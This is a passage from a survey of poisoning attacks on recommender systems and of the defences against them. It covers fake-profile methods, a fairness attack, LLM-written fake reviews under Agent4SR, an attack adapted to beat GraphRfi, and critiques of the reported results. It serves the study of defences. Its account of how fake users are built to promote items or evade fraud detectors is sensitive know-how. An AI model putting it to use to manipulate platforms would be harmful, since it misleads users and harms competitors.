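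The detectors' results on the older attacks are also inflated, because about a third of the accounts in AgentAttack's test were fake, judging from the figures. At an attack size of 1%, most flagged accounts would be genuine, as in the 2018 tests on Amazon data.

Making the fake profiles more realistic weakens some of these attacks. AUSH reached 16.8% of users on the item-based autoencoder with its discriminator and 18.5% without it, averaged over random and unpopular targets. On Douban, DLDA's hit ratio on LightGCN was 0.29% with the loss that spreads the fake users out and 0.36% without it. Putting the trigger and the target together in only 30% of IndirectAD's fake profiles lowered the second detector's AUC from 0.72 to 0.61, but also lowered the attack's hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

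On the two MovieLens datasets, though, DLDA's spreading loss slightly raised the hit ratio. The two aims don't have to conflict, since filler items that resemble a real person's choices also link the target to people with those tastes.

### An attack on fairness

All of these attacks leave one clue, a target item that the fake users have in common. The attack in Wang and Ge (2026), *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, has no target item. Its aim is to make the recommender serve one group of users worse than another, for instance to damage a competitor's reputation or get it into legal trouble. Wang and Ge measure the gap between men and women as

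$$\text{Unfair}=\left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1}F(u)-\frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2}F(u)\right|$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the two groups and F(*u*) is the accuracy of user *u*'s recommendations. If the average accuracy is 0.20 for men and 0.18 for women, the gap is 0.02. An attack that changes these to 0.21 and 0.15 triples it. The formula ignores which group loses, and the gap can also grow because one group's recommendations get better.

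The attack uses reinforcement learning to build each fake profile one item at a time. A graph network computes embeddings from the genuine clicks and the fake clicks so far, so each choice reflects how earlier ones changed the graph. A second network tracks the order of the choices. The attack then picks the next item and decides whether to label the profile as a man or a woman, because some platforms use that information to correct unfairness. Periodically, it retrains a surrogate recommender on the fake data and receives the gap as its reward. The surrogate is also trained for fairness, in case the real recommender is.

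The attacker needs some or all of the click data but no knowledge of the victim model. Wang and Ge tested two types of recommender on two datasets, each with and without fairness training, and report that their attack increased unfairness more than the attacks they compared it with. A platform that looks for items with a sudden burst of clicks could easily miss this attack, because the harm is visible only when the two groups' recommendations are compared.

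## Defences for graph-based recommenders

A platform can look for fake users, train its recommender so that false data do less harm, or prove a limit on the harm. Detection and robust training have both lowered attackers' hit ratios in tests, sometimes to zero, but mostly against attackers who didn't know about the defence. The one proven limit holds against any attacker who adds only a handful of fake users, but it doesn't cover promotion attacks.

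### A recommender with a built-in fraud detector

The rating-based detectors in the 2018 and 2021 tests made a yes-or-no decision about each user before training, and many of the users they flagged were genuine. GraphRfi, the subject of *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, keeps everyone and gives suspicious users less influence. It trains two components together. A graph network predicts star ratings, starting from features of each user such as the number and variety of their ratings and the days between the first and the last. A classifier made of decision trees then estimates the probability *P*ᵤ that user *u* is genuine. It also sees how badly the graph network predicts the user's ratings, on the theory that genuine people are more consistent. The combined loss is

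$$L=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i)\in E}P_u\,(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui})^2+\lambda L_{\text{fraud}}$$

where E is the set of ratings and *L*_fraud penalises the classifier for contradicting the known labels. If *P*ᵤ is 0.95 for one user and 0.05 for another, the same prediction error counts 19 times as much for the first.

This reduces a fake rating's effect on the training loss, but the rating remains an edge in the graph, and the formula does not stop embeddings from propagating along it.

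GraphRfi also needs examples of known fraudsters. In the Yelp data, these were users whose reviews Yelp's own filter had marked as fake. In the Amazon film and television data, they were users whose reviews were rated helpful by fewer than 30% of voters. Fraudsters made up 30% of the users in both datasets. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of fraudsters it finds with the share of flagged users who are fraudsters, was 0.990 on Yelp and 0.976 on Amazon. The Amazon score means little because the user features include the ratio of helpful to unhelpful votes, and the same votes were used to define the fraudsters. On Yelp, the detector learned to imitate Yelp's filter, including its mistakes.

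The 2020 tests measured errors in predicted ratings, not hit ratios. With all the fraudsters in the Yelp training data, GraphRfi's error was 15.5% lower than that of matrix factorisation, compared with 0.8% lower when there were none. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured hit ratios in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. They added GraphRfi to LightGCN, trained its detector on fake users from the random attack, and ran four attacks with 1% fake users and five unpopular targets. On Gowalla, adding GraphRfi was followed by mixed results: the average target's hit ratio in the top 50 fell from 0.234% to 0.099% under the random attack and from 0.718% to 0.564% under RevAdv, but rose from 0.639% to 0.710% under the bandwagon attack. On Yelp, GraphRfi didn't reduce the hit ratio even under the random attack, on which its detector was trained (0.434% with GraphRfi, 0.381% without).

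Zhang and colleagues measured the cost in ordinary accuracy on matrix factorisation. GraphRfi lowered it by 8% on Gowalla and 1% on Yelp.

### Fake users with the wrong label

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers design new ones around it. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, tested GraphRfi against MetaC, a new attack designed to get around it, in which the attacker knows the data and the full algorithm. MetaC represents each possible fake rating as a set of probabilities for one to five stars, trains the recommender for 100 steps, and uses the summed gradients from those steps to improve the probabilities. After many rounds, it keeps each fake user's 15 most probable ratings.

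Lai and colleagues assumed that the platform had already caught 30% of the fake users and labelled the rest as genuine. Because GraphRfi treats its labels as correct, the suspicion scores of the mislabelled fake users fell during training almost to those of genuine users, so these fake users got nearly full weight. MetaC achieved higher hit ratios against GraphRfi than any of the older attacks in the comparison.

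Deleting the fake users that the platform had caught sometimes made things worse, because the detector then had fewer examples to learn from.

Lai and colleagues also propose a repair, PDR, which treats each label as a first guess. A user with the label "genuine" starts with a 20% probability of being fake. If the classifier's own estimate is confidently high, PDR moves the guess a twentieth of the way towards it, for example from 0.20 to 0.235 when the estimate is 0.90. These are the hit ratios in the top ten for matrix factorisation, with 1% fake users from MetaC:

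| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Detector that trusts its labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Chicago | 21.4% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon films | 18.3% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |

On Yelp, the detector provides most of the protection even when it trusts its labels, and doubting them adds three percentage points. On Amazon, neither version helps much. (The Amazon recommender is an odd one. Its catalogue has 71,187 items, yet five random targets already averaged 18.3% before the attack, as if one of them were on nearly everyone's list.)

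Lai and colleagues measured only the targets' hit ratios, so PDR's effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown. MetaC also seems to have optimised these fake users on the recommender without PDR. If so, PDR has not yet been tested against the kind of attacker that defeated GraphRfi.

### TH-GNN and accounts run by language models

Fake users can now post written reviews as well as ratings. In the Agent4SR attack, a language model invents a persona, chooses items to suit it, and writes 10 to 20 fluent reviews. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector for such accounts. The detector combines a graph of users, reviews and items with the text of the reviews and item descriptions and the times of each user's activity. The times are meant to reveal bursts, since an attacker who runs many accounts may run them all at once. The detector gives each user a score, and the platform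 removes users who score above 0.5 and trains LightGCN on the rest.

Swarup and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.870 over five attacks and four datasets. On Agent4SR the average was 0.825, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, a detector that uses only the text. They also report that filtering restored most of the accuracy LightGCN had lost. For example, under an attack designed on a surrogate graph model, filtering raised HR@10 for genuine users on MovieLens-1M from 0.293 to 0.374. They don't give hit ratios for the target items, so the results don't show how much promotion the filter prevents.

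There are more serious reasons to doubt the results. These are the reported false-alarm rates, the shares of genuine users that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | Surrogate graph attack | Agent4SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH-GNN | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Rating statistics | 8.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| SemanticShield | 6.8% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
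| Anti-FakeU | 7.8% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 11.0% |

The averages are identical on all four datasets, which range from 6,040 MovieLens users to 294,000 Amazon book buyers, so one table covers them all. Every row also rises in equal steps. Independent measurements would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern.

The F1 scores don't fit the other figures either. At an attack size of 1%, TH-GNN reportedly finds 89.6% of fake users and flags 4.1% of genuine ones. With 1,000 genuine users and ten fake ones, it would find nine of the fake users and wrongly flag 41 genuine ones, giving an F1 score of about 0.30. The reported score is 0.872, which would require about a fifth of the tested accounts to be fake.

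Swarup and colleagues tested TH-GNN only on simulated fake users, each with a budget of 10% of the catalogue. On Amazon's books this would be 15,200 ratings, while the average genuine user has nine. If the fake users used their full budget, a platform could find them by counting ratings. They write that SemanticShield does no better than chance on data without reviews, but they report scores between 0.71 and 0.80 for it on MovieLens-1M, which has no reviews. They credit the graph-based detector Anti-FakeU to different people and a different year than other papers do, and they describe its method differently, so it isn't clear what they ran. They didn't compare TH-GNN with GraphRfi or any other defence built into a recommender.

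Timing was the most useful signal in TH-GNN's own tests, and removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.872 to 0.821. But the attacks in the comparison had no real timestamps, so Swarup and colleagues had to supply them, and the detector may have learned patterns in the timestamps they chose. An attacker who knew about the timing check could spread each account's activity over weeks, a case they leave to future work. Combining text, timing and the graph is a reasonable idea, but someone would have to reproduce these results before they could count as evidence for it.

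### Cutting the target item out of the graph

Trust-GRS, the defence that Mu and colleagues built for graph recommenders, needs no labels. It relies on a difference that they observed under nine attacks on LightGCN: early in training, the loss falls faster for fake users than for genuine ones. They suspect that this is because the fake users are few and resemble one another. Trust-GRS uses the difference as follows:

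1. Train the recommender for five passes through the data and take the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Rank the items by how many suspects clicked them, using a version of PageRank, and scale the results to probabilities between 0 and 1. Items that no suspect clicked get 0.
3. Set the probability to 1 for items above a threshold α, by default 0.6, and to 0 for the others.
4. Give every user the average probability of the items they clicked.
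5. Train the recommender again, and in each propagation step multiply what a node passes on by the probability that it is genuine.

Step 5 deals with the edges that GraphRfi leaves in place. It acts mainly on the target item, which no longer passes information to other nodes. A fake user with five targets and 28 filler items is assigned only a 5/33 (0.15) probability of being fake, so its embedding still propagates at 85% strength.

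For contrastive models, Trust-GRS also changes the InfoNCE loss. It multiplies the similarity of two different nodes by

$$f_D=P_1P_2+\beta\,|P_1-P_2|$$

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the nodes are genuine and β is 10. The factor is 1 for two nodes that are certainly genuine and 10 for a genuine node and a fake one, so training pushes the fake node away much harder.

Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks with 5% fake users and five unpopular targets. On LightGCN with MovieLens-1M data, the CLeaR attack had the highest hit ratio in the top 50, at 0.0029. On the contrastive model SimGCL, its hit ratio was 0.095, or about 570 of 6,040 people. Trust-GRS reduced the hit ratio to zero, the value without an attack, in both cases and for every other attack they report. Deleting the users with the lowest loss worked much worse in an earlier trial. It lowered ordinary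 accuracy by as much as 41%, and the recommender still showed the targets to some people.

How much accuracy Trust-GRS loses depends on its threshold. It needed no threshold against AUSH and two other attacks on MovieLens-1M. Against CLeaR, the hit ratio stayed at 0.0022 without a threshold and reached zero only at a threshold of 0.6. Lower thresholds catch more targets but also flag items that were not targeted, and accuracy fell by up to 31% under CLeaR. Mu and colleagues report little effect on data without fake users.

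The Trust-GRS paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about the defence, although it suggests that future attacks could smooth out the differences between genuine and fake data. The method depends on fake users being easy to learn and sharing their targets, and CLeaR's fake users were already harder to separate from genuine ones. An attacker might also get a competitor's product flagged by having many fake users click it. The product would then stop influencing even the genuine users who clicked it. The tests don't measure how easy this would be.

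### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for embeddings that fit the clicks. Adversarial training looks for embeddings that still fit the clicks after a small shift in the worst possible direction. Each training step works out that shift and then lowers the loss both with and without it:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=L(\Theta)+\lambda L(\Theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}$$

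Θ stands for the embeddings, ε for the length of the shift, and λ for the weight of the second loss. SharpAP uses the same loss-increasing step in an attack.

In the earlier example of a user who watched a western and not a musical, the western scores 0.63 higher and the BPR loss is 0.43. If only the user's embedding can move, the worst shift of length 0.2 takes it from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.76, 0.34), which reduces the score difference to 0.38 and raises the loss to 0.52. Training therefore widens the gap between the two films' scores so that the western would stay well ahead after such a shift.

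Adversarial training makes a recommender tolerate small shifts in its embeddings. This might help against poisoning, which also shifts embeddings, but the protection is unreliable because the fake clicks are part of the training data, so adversarial training preserves their influence too. On Douban, the GOAT attack got its target items recommended to more users under APR, the standard adversarial version of BPR, than under BPR itself.

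Zhang and colleagues argue that APR goes wrong by applying the same shift to everyone. Attacks reach only a minority of users, so a large shift needlessly disturbs the rest and a small one protects too little. In their tests on Gowalla, the users most often reached were those with the lowest training loss, perhaps because the model learns the false connections in their neighbourhood as precisely as the true ones. Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training or VAT, is meant to give these users larger shifts. It replaces ε with a constant times

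$$g_u=\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\Big)^{-1}\right)$$

where *L*ᵤ is the user's loss and *L̄* is the average. As printed, this formula does the reverse. It gives 0.12 to a user with half the average loss and 0.88 to one with one and a half times the average. A missing minus sign would explain it, but even then *g*ᵤ would drop from almost 1 to almost 0 as a user's loss passed the average.

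These are the average target's hit ratios in the top 50 for LightGCN, with 1% fake users:

| Attack | Gowalla, no defence | Gowalla, APR | Gowalla, VAT | Yelp, no defence | Yelp, APR | Yelp, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.38% | 0.29% | 0.08% |
| Bandwagon | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.26% | 1.29% | 1.05% | 0.69% |
| DLAttack | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.45% | 0.37% | 0.37% |
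| RevAdv | 0.72% | 0.66% | 0.46% | 1.76% | 1.14% | 0.93% |

VAT lowers the hit ratio in every row, by between 19% and 78%, but much of the damage remains. Under RevAdv on Gowalla, each target still reaches about 136 people, down from 214 without VAT. APR's results are less consistent across models. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, APR raised the random attack's hit ratio from 0.15% to 0.20%, while VAT lowered it to 0.12%.

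Adversarial training can improve the recommender's accuracy, which is unusual for a defence. Without an attack, VAT raised the accuracy measure for matrix factorisation from 11.4% to 13.4% on Gowalla and from 3.8% to 4.1% on Yelp. APR achieved most of this gain (13.1% on Gowalla). Zhang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for LightGCN.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which DLAttack designs its fake users to account for the defence. On Gowalla with matrix factorisation, the adapted attack reached 0.033% of users (about ten people) under VAT, compared with 0.028% (about eight) for the ordinary version and 0.201% (about 60) without a defence. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one attack and no graph model. Zhang and colleagues say that RevAdv, the most effective attack against LightGCN in their results, can't adapt because it depends too closely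 on the training loss.

### A guarantee against any fake users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence designed so that no new attack could break it. For a given number *e* of fake users, PORE calculates a number *r* and guarantees that at least *r* of the N items it would recommend to a user without fake users will stay on the list. The guarantee holds whatever the fake users rate, even if each rates the whole catalogue and the attacker uses knowledge of the data, the algorithm and its parameters to adapt to PORE.

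PORE combines votes from many recommenders, each trained on a random sample of users. On MovieLens 100K, each sample contains 200 of the 943 users, and the recommender trained on it recommends one item to each of them, which counts as a vote. PORE repeats this 100,000 times and gives each user the ten items with the most votes. A few fake users can influence only the votes from samples that contain them.

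The guarantee depends on how many such votes there are. With *n* genuine users and samples of *s* users, the number of votes from samples with at least one fake user, for each vote from a sample without any, is

$$t(e)=\frac{n}{n+e}\binom{n+e}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}-1$$

For one fake user this is 943/744 − 1, or 0.27. Suppose Alice gets 100 votes from clean samples, spread evenly over ten items. One fake user adds about 27 votes, and PORE assumes that the attacker controls all of them. That is enough to lift two new items above ten votes each but not three, so at least eight of Alice's items stay on her list. The guarantee then shrinks quickly:

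| Fake users | Votes the attacker may control | Items guaranteed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 61 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 103 | none |

Three fake users are equal to 0.3% of the number of genuine users. The guarantee covers more fake users if the votes are more concentrated, but even if every clean sample recommended the same item to Alice, it would cover at most ten. (These figures ignore the small margin that PORE adds because 100,000 samples are a fraction of all possible ones.) Samples of 50 users would extend the guarantee in the example to 13 fake users, but each recommender would learn from less data.

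PORE's guarantee is much weaker against promotion attacks than it seems. If nine of the ten recommended items stay on every user's list, the target item can still take the tenth place on every list, for a hit ratio of 100%. Only a guarantee that all ten will stay rules this out. Jia and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that degrade recommendations in general and leave a bound on how many users a target item can reach to future work. They report no hit ratios for target items.

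PORE loses little ordinary accuracy. On MovieLens 100K, 35.2% of its recommendations were films that users had rated in the held-out data, compared with 35.0% for a single BPR model. On MovieLens-1M, PORE was slightly worse than a single item-based recommender and clearly better than a single BPR model. These tests sampled more users than the default settings used for the guarantees (300 instead of 200 on MovieLens 100K), although Jia and colleagues report that the sample size made little difference.

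PORE requires much more computation, and Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders on a dataset of ten million ratings. Calculating the guarantee also requires data without fake users, which a platform already under attack may not have. PORE can use any recommender, including LightGCN, but they tested only an item-based method and BPR. Training on so few users at a time might harm a graph model more than these two, because each sample removes most of the paths along which the model propagates embeddings.

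### Evidence from services in operation

Very little published evidence shows that any of these defences works on a live service. All the tests described here used stored data. The Yelp labels used for GraphRfi come closest to live evidence, because Yelp itself had marked those reviews as fake, but the researchers collected them afterwards and trained on them offline. Evidence from live services is also scarce for attacks. Mao and colleagues, for example, leave to future work whether IndirectAD would get past a real platform's fraud and bot detection.

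As an example of dishonest feedback, the GraphRfi paper cites a case in which Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission accused Samsung of hiring students to post negative comments about HTC phones. The case carried a fine of 25 million Taiwanese dollars. Such cases show that companies have a motive to plant dishonest feedback, but not how much the comments changed recommendations or whether a defence would have helped.

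Platforms may defend against poisoning better than the published tests suggest, because they can check things that public datasets leave out, such as how someone registered an account and which device they use. But real attackers can watch which accounts survive and change their methods, which may make the defences less effective than they were in the tests.
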